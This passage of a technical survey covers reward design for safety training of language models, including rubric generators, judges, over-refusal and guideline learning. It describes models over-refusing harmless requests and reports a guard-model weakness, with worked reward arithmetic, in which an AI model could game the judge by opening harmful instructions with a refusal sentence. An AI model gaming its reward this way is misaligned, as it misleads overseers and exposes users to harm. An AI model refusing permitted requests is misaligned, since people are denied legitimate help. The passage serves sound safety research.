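Ding and colleagues train the generator and the responder together. Both use the same base model, with a separate small set of added parameters for each role. At every step the responder writes several answers to a medical question, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. Each answer's reward $r_i$ is its average score. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares it with the other answers to the same question:

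$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A rubric that gives every answer the same score contributes nothing to the differences in $A_i$. This often happens with a fixed rubric once the model has learned to satisfy it.

The generator's own reward has four equally weighted parts. It earns more when its rubric spreads the answers' scores apart, when its criteria differ from each other, and when a judge finds the rubric similar to a reference rubric $R^*$. For the fourth part, the responder revises each of its $M$ answers $y_i$ with the new rubric in view, producing $y_i'$, and the generator earns the average improvement under the reference rubric:

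$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[S(y_i', R^*) - S(y_i, R^*)\big]$$

The reference rubric matters because a spread of scores does not show that the ranking is right. A rubric that reverses the correct ranking produces the same spread.

HealthBench is a set of medical cases with rubrics. On its hardest questions, a 4-billion-parameter model earned 22.5% of the available points before training, 27.8% after training with the reference rubrics alone, and 36.6% with EvoRubrics. A variant without reference rubrics reached 34.0%, but it scored 41.7% on a second medical test, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model.

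The results on safety are weaker. Ding and colleagues tested whether the generated rubrics could pick the better of two answers on safety. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 35.0% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 41.25%. Both did better than their base models but worse than guessing, unless the test counts ties as errors. The safety set seems small, since the percentages fit about 80 pairs. Even so, rubrics that help a model give medical advice may not help it decide what to refuse.

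None of the generators described so far learns from a reward for the refusals and helpful answers it brings about. GuidelineLLM came closest, because its developers kept guidelines for ordinary queries only if the responder still gave a helpful answer. That selected training examples but did not reward the generator directly. EvoRubrics offers a way to do so. The generator would write guidelines for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resemble them, and its reward could be

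$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{harmful request}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

A guideline that always calls for refusal, or always for full help, would earn at most 0.5. The judge would again need the developer's fixed policy as well as the guideline to decide what is safe and helpful.

### Rubrics for agents

An agent can do harm through its actions even if its final message is harmless. For example, it might delete the wrong files and then report that it has finished. RUBAS therefore uses GPT-5.1 to write tasks for tool-using agents and a rubric for each task. The rubric covers the choice of tools, their inputs, the safety of the final message and helpfulness. Each criterion is a filled-in template, such as a requirement that the agent call a particular tool. Ordinary programs can check every criterion except whether the agent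 refused, which requires a judge model.

An answer that meets a share $p$ of the weighted criteria in one area scores $2p - 1$ there, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores. An agent that leaves its reasoning empty loses 0.6, because otherwise it could avoid unsafe reasoning by not reasoning.

The researchers compared this reward with two simpler ones. The first rewarded an agent given a harmful task only if it refused and called no tools. The second was a single verdict from a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Risk in the table is an average over four safety tests.

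| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Refuse and call no tools | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Guard model's verdict | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% |

The rubrics helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. The larger model's risk was only 1.6 points lower with the rubrics than with the simple refusal reward. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards made the agent repeat itself or stop calling tools. RUBAS lowered that model's risk from 37.1% to 28.2% without damaging its tool use.

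In one example of what the simpler rewards can miss, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the other trained models deleted files, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation first.

The researchers also left out each area of criteria in turn on Qwen3-8B. The safety score fell by 12.0 points without the criteria for the final message. It rose by 6.2 points without those for tool inputs, but the tool-use score fell by 3.8, which suggests that an agent can look safer partly because it is less able to carry out tasks. The tool-use test checks whether agents call functions correctly, not how often they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

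### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use per-query guidelines to reward refusals in ordinary conversation. The reward also covers the chain of thought, which can contain harmful details even when the answer refuses. For each harmful request, GPT-4o gives four scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}$$

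A different model writes guidelines for three of these scores in advance. One describes the risks that good reasoning about the request should identify, another lists harmful content that could appear, and the third lists safe advice the answer could offer. A refusal that suggests a safe alternative therefore scores higher than a bare refusal, whereas under Mu and colleagues' rules for hard refusals the same suggestion would lower its score.

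The consistency score doesn't use a guideline. It gives up to 0.4 for whether the answer follows from the reasoning, 0.3 for whether the answer avoids adding new facts or arguments, and 0.3 for whether both take the same position on safety. The prompt for this score contains the reasoning and the answer but not the user's request. A needless refusal can therefore get full marks for consistency if the reasoning contains an invented danger and the answer repeats it, so the mistake can only be penalised through the other scores.

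Sun and colleagues tested whether the guidelines make the judge more accurate. With guidelines, GPT-4o's average error relative to human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller judge, fell from 0.279 to 0.201. This is fairly direct evidence for using per-query guidelines as a reward standard, although the test measured the judge's accuracy, not how much the trained model gains from it.

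The next table compares the full method with two training runs that used a single verdict on safety as the reward. All start from the same 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT without jailbreaks | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Safe answers, BSA | Sound safety reasoning, BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 53.2% | 71.8% | 24.6% |
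| Single reward, GRPO | 92.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| Single reward, PPO | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 77.9% |

PPO is another reinforcement learning method, and BSA is a test that examines the reasoning as well as the answer. The single reward alone made nearly all the answers safe. The detailed rewards mainly improved the reasoning, which is unsurprising because the single reward depended only on whether the response was safe. Removing the consistency reward lowered the combined BSA score from 78.0 to 47.9. SAVeR² also differs from the other runs in its choice of training data and in a step that stops safety updates from damaging mathematical and coding ability, so the guidelines may not account for the whole gain.

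These rewards apply to harmful requests, and a model trained only on them refused 47.7% of harmless requests on average across three tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Sun and colleagues then added harmless requests with their own guidelines, which describe how to reason that the request is harmless and then answer it. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell to 22.3%, still far above the original model's, and the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

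### Vague criteria

A criterion such as "avoids harmful detail" requires the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Even a narrower statement can be hard to apply. In a test by Mu and colleagues, their largest judge was right 98.3% of the time about whether an answer said the model couldn't help, but only 82.9% of the time about whether it fully complied.

Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, show that more concrete criteria can help in technical subjects. They collected wrong solutions, had a model identify the errors, and turned these into lists of about 250 items, each describing an error and how to recognise it. A judge with such a list detected faulty solutions in mathematics, coding and chemical engineering up to 11.6% more accurately than one without it. For car theft, an equivalent item would be "names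 a tool for opening a locked car". But a concrete list can miss a method nobody thought to include, so the judge still needs a general criterion from the policy.

A developer can find vague criteria by having two judges mark the same answers on each criterion separately, then rewrite the criteria on which the judges often disagree. But judges can agree on a criterion that rewards the wrong behaviour, so the developer can also score answers of known quality, including a stock refusal of a harmless request. If the refusal scores well, training on the rubric will teach the model to over-refuse.

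Mu and colleagues ran such a check before reinforcement learning, counting how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. With the largest judge, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests that deserved help. With the smallest, it happened in 5.2% and 32.7%. A weak judge therefore erred most often on harmless requests, where it frequently ranked a worse answer above full help. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained with Qwen2.5-7B as its judge gave almost as many safe answers as one trained with GPT-4o, but that comparison did not measure over-refusal, where a weaker judge would be more likely to cause problems.

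### Errors that the generator and judge share

If the generator wrongly treats naming toxic gases as dangerous, it may write a rubric that rewards refusing the question about cleaners. A judge that makes the same mistake will accept both the rubric and the refusal. Liu and colleagues use one model to write and check rubrics, so such an error could pass their filter if the preference labels agreed with it. Ding and colleagues warn that training both roles from one base model can amplify shared biases.

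RUBAS compared rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks with a set that people had revised. The three models' rubrics gave broadly similar scores, but the human-revised set was generally stricter. This suggests that the models were lenient in similar ways, which limits the benefit of using different models and would not have shown up in a comparison among them. GPT-5.1's rubrics were closest to the human-revised set, with an average difference of 0.115, about the same as the variation of 0.120 among its own rubrics when it wrote them five times.

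People can expose a shared error by labelling a sample of answers using the policy, without seeing the rubric. The sample should include requests where the rubric calls for refusal but the policy allows help, because random requests may contain few disagreements. Sun and colleagues found 90 to 94% agreement between GPT-4o's scores and people's on the four parts of the reward, but they note that this does not rule out systematic bias. If most of the remaining errors concerned one topic, such as chemistry, training could still teach the model to refuse questions about it.

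### Refusal wording mistaken for safety

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models are misled when a harmful answer opens with a refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." They took harmful answers and added only a refusal sentence at the start. As a control, they added sentences that contained no refusal, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the share of harmful answers that a guard labelled harmful in their original form but harmless with at least one of three added sentences.

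| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The training data probably explains this. WildGuard was trained on 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". The data included no refusals followed by harmful content, so the model could learn to classify a response as safe based on the apology alone. The two Nemotron guards were trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations and offers of other help, and refusals affected them little more than the control sentences did.

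A complete refusal has more effect than a fragment. "I cannot" misled WildGuard on 4.6% of harmful answers, while the full apology misled it on 37.7%. A refusal at the end of an answer can also mislead a guard. With the refusal there, Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard whose training data is not public, missed 39.1% of harmful answers on one test.

In reinforcement learning, a model could learn to exploit this weakness. Suppose it answers the car thief with "I can't help with that" followed by full instructions. The helpfulness reward is 2.4, and the judge gives a probability of 0.95 that the answer refuses. If the judge also gives a probability of 0.97 that the answer contains disallowed content, the total under the same invented weights is 2.4 + 1.9 − 3.88 = 0.42, below both real refusals. If the opening sentence lowers that probability to 0.10, the total becomes 2.4 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 3.9, above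 the polite refusal's 2.09.

The added sentence also gains credit when the judge is accurate, because plain instructions scored −1.34. A developer can prevent this by letting disallowed content cancel all other credit. Sun and colleagues' prompt for scoring over-refusal does this by setting the score to zero if the answer contains harmful advice. Safe-completion rewards have a similar effect because they multiply safety and helpfulness. Neither method helps if the judge misses the harmful content.

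Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by finding and suppressing a small set of internal components in each guard. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers missed because of an opening refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Their test with added sentences is also a simple way to check any judge before using it for training. The developer needs harmful answers that the judge already labels correctly, and the control sentences show how many verdicts would change after any addition. The test is worth repeating on the model's own answers during training, since the model may find a wording that the original three sentences did not cover.

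## Limiting refusals of harmless requests

The guard models in that test wrongly treated an apology as a sign of safety. Refusal training can produce a similar error, in which a model learns to refuse harmless requests because they are worded like harmful ones.

### How refusals spread

Models can learn to refuse harmless requests even when every training example has the right label. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes models trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of harmful requests, but also more than 20% of harmless ones that resembled them. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

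Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this through gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters. For a harmless request $x$, they measure the model's preference for refusing as

$$m = \log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

A small training step on harmful requests, with learning rate $\eta$, changes this preference by about

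$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\bar g \cdot (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})$$

Here $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from the harmful requests, while $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients that would train the model to refuse or answer the harmless request $x$. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful requests' gradients were more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, so training the model to refuse those requests also tended to make it refuse $x$. The harmful requests' gradients were also similar to each other, so their effects added up.

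Ordinary features of a request can trigger a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before refusal training, and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71.4% when harmless examples made up most of the weight in training.

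Models trained to cite safety rules in their reasoning can still refuse harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models on STAR-1, a dataset of such reasoning, with harmless examples added. When a user asked how to beat his wife at checkers, one of these models considered its harassment policy, reasoned that winning could be a way to belittle her, and refused. After the model matched the request to a rule, the rest of its reasoning justified that match. A generated guideline could have the same effect if it names a danger without specifying what the model may still help with.

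### Harmless versions of harmful requests

The developer can counter this first in the choice of training requests. Xue and colleagues used 248 of their rewritten requests, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset:

| Harmless training examples | Refusals, harmless JailbreakBench requests | Refusals, OR-Bench hard set | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench |
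|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 10% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 96% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 rewritten requests | 56% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The small matched set reduced over-refusal much more than the large general one, but it led to more unsafe answers, and the model still refused far more often than before training. The increase in unsafe answers was larger in reinforcement learning, where the rate was 25.3% instead of 8.2%. All these rates are rough because they come from searching for refusal phrases.

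The rewritten requests have to stay close to the originals. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser versions that dropped one detail, refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21% to 55%, while unsafe answers fell to 3.5%. A guideline generator could write a close but harmless version of each harmful request, along with a guideline for each. For a request to fill a room with gas from household cleaners, the harmless version might be a question about how to air a room after using them.

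### What the refusal says

The wording of the target answers matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
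|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Models trained on the reasons alone, without the stock sentence, answered nearly twice as many harmless questions but were slightly less safe. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, they were about as safe as models trained on both the reasons and the stock sentence.

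A fixed opening seems in itself to make the model refuse more harmless requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Varying the refusal sentence among 15 versions raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 55%. The model may learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a risky word appears, and then continue as it did in training.

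A per-query guideline is well suited to producing the best-performing kind of answer, because it can specify which action the answer should name and why that action is harmful. Kim and Kim did not test this directly, because they obtained their reasons by having a model edit existing refusals.

### Looking up rules only when needed

Wang and colleagues propose Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), which gives the model a tool for searching a document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories. The model decides for each request whether to use the tool. If it does, the tool returns a few relevant rules, and the model considers whether they apply before it answers.

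The model is first trained on 3,429 examples that a larger model wrote using the tool. They consist of 980 harmful requests, 1,469 harmless but sensitive requests answered after a search, and 980 sensitive requests answered directly. The loss excludes the text the tool returned, so the model learns when to search and how to use the results, but not to recite the rules.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward in the style of rule-based rewards:

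$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

- **Safety, $R_s$:** 1.5 for a safe answer to a harmful request and 0.5 for a safe answer to a sensitive one.
- **Compliance, $R_c$:** 1 for helping with a sensitive request.
- **Faulty retrieval, $P_r$:** 0.4 for each error in using the tool, such as a missing search term.
- **Invented rules, $P_h$:** a factor that cancels the whole reward if the model claims to have looked up rules but did not.
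- **Format, $P_f$:** a penalty for malformed responses, such as one without an answer.

A helpful answer to a sensitive request can therefore earn 1.5, and a needless refusal 0.5.

During this stage the model searched more and more often. A penalty of just 0.1 for each search on a sensitive request made it stop searching on those requests within 50 steps. Wang and colleagues instead multiply each answer's advantage, its reward relative to other answers to the same request, by a weight that is larger for whichever choice is rarer, searching or not searching. If six of eight answers use search and two do not, the weights are about 0.85 for the six and 1.46 for the two, before any limits apply.

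The table gives averages over five tests of each kind:

| Method | Qwen3-4B: safe answers | Qwen3-4B: over-refusal | Qwen3-14B: safe answers | Qwen3-14B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7% | 6.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Search tool without training | 92.8% | 23.4% | 97.7% | 28.4% |
| STAR-1 | 90.2% | 22.0% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples | 83.1% | 18.2% | 88.5% | 15.0% |
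| ASCL, first stage | 96.0% | 16.3% | 97.6% | 17.0% |
| ASCL, both stages | 98.9% | 6.0% | 98.6% | 5.8% |

The full method is much safer than the original models, with the same average over-refusal. However, the 4B model's over-refusal fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench's hard set but rose from 2.6% to 6.0% on the other four tests together. The sensitive requests in the first stage of training came from OR-Bench, which may explain why the improvement is limited to that test. The same judge, Qwen3-Guard, supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the model may have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

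It is also unclear how much the tool itself reduces over-refusal. Wang and colleagues trained another version on similar reasoning without searches, and the disadvantage they report is weaker general reasoning. Weighting rare choices also helped reasoning more than refusals, and the 4B model's over-refusal was lower without it, at 4.4%.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests

ASCL gives a needless refusal a third of the full reward because the answer is safe. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, remove this credit in a method called TARS, which scores the two kinds of request differently:

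$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_n & \text{if the request is harmless} \end{cases}$$

The factor $r_f$ is 1 if the response has the required reasoning format and 0 otherwise. A moderation model scores the answer for several kinds of harm, and the safety reward $r_s$ is 1 if the highest score $s$ is below 0.1, and $1-s$ otherwise. The helpfulness reward $r_n$ is a general reward model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

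Training only on harmful requests fails here too. A model could answer a question about Molotov cocktails with "Cocktails are sweet" and receive the full safety reward. When the researchers trained a model this way, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 requests, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger share of harmful requests made the model safer but also made it refuse more and reason less. Half of the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, and half were ambiguous requests from OR-Bench, such as one for a tutorial on running a clearly labelled parody account of a public figure. Adding the ambiguous requests reduced refusals on XSTest without making the model less safe. Since no training data came from XSTest, this is better evidence of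 a general improvement than ASCL's result on OR-Bench.

Separating the rewards mattered less. Kim and colleagues got about as good a trade-off between safety and refusals when they used the general reward model for harmful requests too. Separate rewards mainly gave a wider range of models to choose from, including safer ones that refused more.

### Rewarding help within limits

TARS needs a label for each request, but many requests are dual-use, meaning the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. OpenAI's safe-completion training therefore judges the answer against its specification. In the supervised stage, the model learns to give the limited answers that the newer policy allows and to offer an alternative when it has to refuse.

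Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, and they lower the safety score according to the severity of the violation. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and suggesting something useful. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, while a fuller answer with a minor violation might score 0.5 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.45. An ordinary answer to a plainly harmless request keeps its full safety score, so a refusal has no advantage.

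GPT-5 declined a request for the electrical values for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. Instead, it offered a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers compared them on 2,000 requests related to wrongdoing, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures were also less severe, although an automated judge rated it slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. The automated helpfulness scores cover only safe answers and do not give a separate over-refusal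 rate.

Limited answers can still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. General answers to the dual-use versions were often unsafe because they still revealed mechanisms or weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. This may partly be because some requests are easier to redirect. Still, a guideline about car thieves' methods could call for advice on protecting a car from theft, which is safer than just calling for less detail.

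Safe completion was also rare in *DUAL-Bench* (2025), an earlier test with images. The GPT-5 models had the highest rates, averaging 7.9%.

### Reporting both errors on closely matched requests

Like XSTest, the biology test *RefusalBench* (2026) includes requests that a model should refuse. It has 15 of these alongside its main set of 141. Developers should always report over-refusal together with unsafe answers, and give the results for each test as well as the average. Reporting only the average would hide the increase on four of ASCL's five tests.

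The harmless requests should closely resemble the harmful ones and come from a source that the developer did not use in training. Scoring matched requests together reveals inconsistency. *OpenSafeIntent* has three versions of each task, and a model that is safe on 90% of the requests in each version could be safe on all three versions of 90% of the tasks. If its failures are independent, the share is only $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions.

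That score measures only safety, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. For refusal training, developers could score matched requests, such as the two about household cleaners, as a pair. The model would pass only if it answered the harmless request and withheld the method in the other. A model that refused both or answered both in full would score zero.

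## A complete run with one guideline learned from a few examples

Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment (SGASA), a method by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, combines several of the steps described so far. A model compares harmful and harmless examples of one kind of disguised request, writes a guideline for telling them apart, and corrects it. This single pattern guideline covers all requests of that kind, so SGASA doesn't test guidelines written for each query. The model can then learn to answer without the guideline. The first version, from 2025, used older models based on DeepSeek-R1, and the 2026 version uses Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

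### Writing and revising the guideline

A run has five steps:

1. **Collect seeds.** The developer supplies a small set of labelled prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. **Expand the set.** The model writes more prompts in the style of the seeds. In the first version, it also classified prompts as harmful or harmless to check them.
3. **Draft a guideline.** The model compares the two groups. Its instructions in the first version were to look for differences between a prompt's wording and its purpose, identify the type of attack, and explain how to refuse the harmful prompts and help with the others.
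4. **Revise it four times.** Before each revision, the model receives up to eight harmful prompts that the current guideline missed and up to eight harmless ones that it led the model to refuse.
5. **Select a version.** The model scores the versions and keeps the best.

The score is the simple average of how often the model responds safely to harmful prompts and how often it responds to harmless ones without refusing.

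Suppose the first draft of the guideline treats all fiction as harmless. It would then allow a request for a story in which a thief teaches an apprentice to defeat a particular lock. To fix this, the model might add a rule to refuse stories about theft, which would block an ordinary crime story. Given that second mistake as an example, the model could write a better rule: answer if the story works without a usable method, and leave the method out if it doesn't.

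*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, used only the first kind of mistake. The researchers attacked a model with harmful prompts, and GPT-3.5-turbo picked out the bad answers. GPT-4 wrote principles from these failures, the original model revised its answers using the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. They then repeated the process with the new model. GPT-4 was given no examples of the model refusing harmless requests, so nothing in the process corrected principles that made the model refuse too much.

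Even with both kinds of example, a guideline can stay too close to its seeds. One guideline printed with the first version of SGASA came from comparing a disguised request about smuggling with a harmless question about ending a C program. It correctly describes the smuggling request as crime presented as education, but its sample refusal includes an offer to discuss "best practices for safely terminating C programs", which is no use to someone asking about smuggling. A person reading the guideline could spot this fault.

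In five of six settings (two prompt collections and three model sizes), the model chose the version that did best under outside evaluation. Picking at random among five versions would succeed about one time in five. A better comparison would be a simple rule, such as always taking the last revision, which might work nearly as well if revisions usually help.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for revisions. Its system revises an AI agent's safety prompt and a library of short procedures, changing one component at a time and running the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps a change only if the average reward rises by a set margin and neither safety nor ordinary work gets worse. The reward comes from rule-based checks, such as whether an attacker's planted instruction succeeded, rather than from the agent's opinion of its own answers. Such checks are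 easier to write for an agent's actions than for a conversation about car theft.

### Results with the guideline in the prompt

Wang, Zhu and colleagues first tested the guideline by leaving it in the prompt. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, the guideline raised Qwen3-8B's average of the two success rates from 0.726 to 0.960. Across both collections, the gains for the 8B and 14B models ranged from 20.0 to 45.5 percentage points.

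With a fixed policy in the prompt, the 8B model reached 0.896. The generated guideline did better, but the two texts differ in content as well as authorship. Wang, Zhu and colleagues based the fixed policy on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which prohibits customers from using the company's services for purposes such as weapons development, academic dishonesty and real-money gambling. It has no rule about requests disguised as fiction. It also doesn't explain how to recognise a harmless question that resembles a forbidden one, so a model applying it literally might refuse to explain poker odds.

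The generated guideline came from examples of the same kind of prompt used in the test. A test of whether generation itself helps would need an equally specific fixed text, such as a guideline that a person spent an hour writing from the same seeds. The experiment does show that, at least for the 8B model, a general list of forbidden uses is a weak substitute for instructions about a particular kind of disguise.

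OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are still rules for customers. They also forbid using OpenAI's models to write rubrics, or to create or filter training data, for a model meant to replace them. A developer of a competing model would therefore need a different generator. SGASA avoids this problem because the model writes its own guideline.

### Writing a guideline and following one

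On the 4B model, by contrast, the fixed policy did better than the model's own guideline. With its own guideline, the model scored 0.776 on WildJailbreak. The guideline was weak because it allowed harmful requests when they had a fictional setting. The labels marked which prompts were harmful, but the model had to work out why, and it seems to have taken the fictional setting as a reason to help.

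The 4B model could follow a good guideline but could not write one. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave it the guideline written by the 8B model, its score rose to 0.928, closing more than four fifths of the gap to the 8B model's 0.960.

A developer training a small model should therefore use a larger model to write the guideline, which adds little work because there is only one text to generate. The choice of generator mattered much less in *Safety Mid-Training*, but its generator had a reference answer to work from, whereas SGASA's generator has to find the distinguishing feature itself.

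The 4B result also shows a limit of self-evaluation. Choosing the best of five drafts can't help much if all five contain the same mistake. If the model also treats the fictional framing as an excuse when it scores answers, it may rate a harmful story as safe and leave it uncorrected. Having a larger model or a person read the final text would be a simple safeguard.

### Training the guideline into the model

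For the last stage, context distillation, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples, all derived from WildJailbreak. The table compares the results for Qwen3-8B. In two of the rows, the separate rates are lower limits calculated from their average. If two rates average 0.960, each must be at least 0.920, because neither can exceed 1.

| Condition | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Average |
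|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 0.486 | 0.967 | 0.726 |
| OpenAI's policy in the prompt | At least 0.79 | At least 0.79 | 0.896 |
| Own guideline in the prompt | At least 0.92 | At least 0.92 | 0.960 |
| Trained, no guideline in the prompt | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.867 |

The trained model is much safer than the original, but it does worse than the guided model on both measures. Most of the gap is on harmless prompts, where the trained model refuses about one in six, compared with one in thirty before training and at most one in twelve with the guideline in the prompt.

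How much this matters depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts in this disguised style and 50 are harmful. At the rates in the table, training would prevent about 21 unsafe answers and cause about 127 extra refusals. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it would prevent about three unsafe answers for each extra refusal. Both the average in the table and the score the model uses to choose its guideline weight the two kinds of prompt equally.

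Going from no examples to 200 of each kind made the model much safer, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. The first version of SGASA shows a similar trade-off when the number of examples stays the same but the mix changes. With more harmless examples in preference training, the safety of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildJailbreak fell from 0.914 to 0.876, while the share of harmless prompts it did not over-refuse rose from 0.843 to 0.886, so the average barely changed (0.879 to 0.881). In the same version, adding supervised examples at an equal ratio made little difference on WildJailbreak but gave erratic results on harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

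Training sometimes works better than prompting. In the PolicyAlign experiments, supervised training made models safer than a general policy in the prompt did. On WildJailbreak, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after training was well under half the rate with the policy in the prompt, for both the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also reported that the trained model did better than the same model with principles in its prompt.

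Two differences may explain why SGASA's result went the other way. The guideline was written for this one kind of prompt, so keeping it in the model's input already worked very well and left training little room to improve. Qwen3 can also reason at length about a text in its prompt, whereas the Qwen2.5 models answer directly. A developer who can accept the longer prompt may do best to keep the guideline in it for the 8B model, because 400 training examples may be too few to teach the model everything the text conveys.

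In an example from the first version, a user asked for instructions for making an illegal drug, presented as a thought experiment about a world without medicines. Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal and dangerous, but answered anyway. After SGASA training, the model checked the request against the guidelines in its reasoning, identified the user's aim and refused, offering to explain the chemistry of a legal drug such as aspirin.

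The original model's mistake is common. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, found that guidance aimed at the reasoning could improve it without reliably making the answer safe, and that guidance aimed only at the answer could leave harmful reasoning in place. The paper's method therefore has the model draft its reasoning, revise it under one instruction, and write the answer under another. SGASA uses one guideline for both the reasoning and the answer, so its training data should be checked for harmful reasoning that ends in a polite refusal.

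### Attacks that adapt to the model

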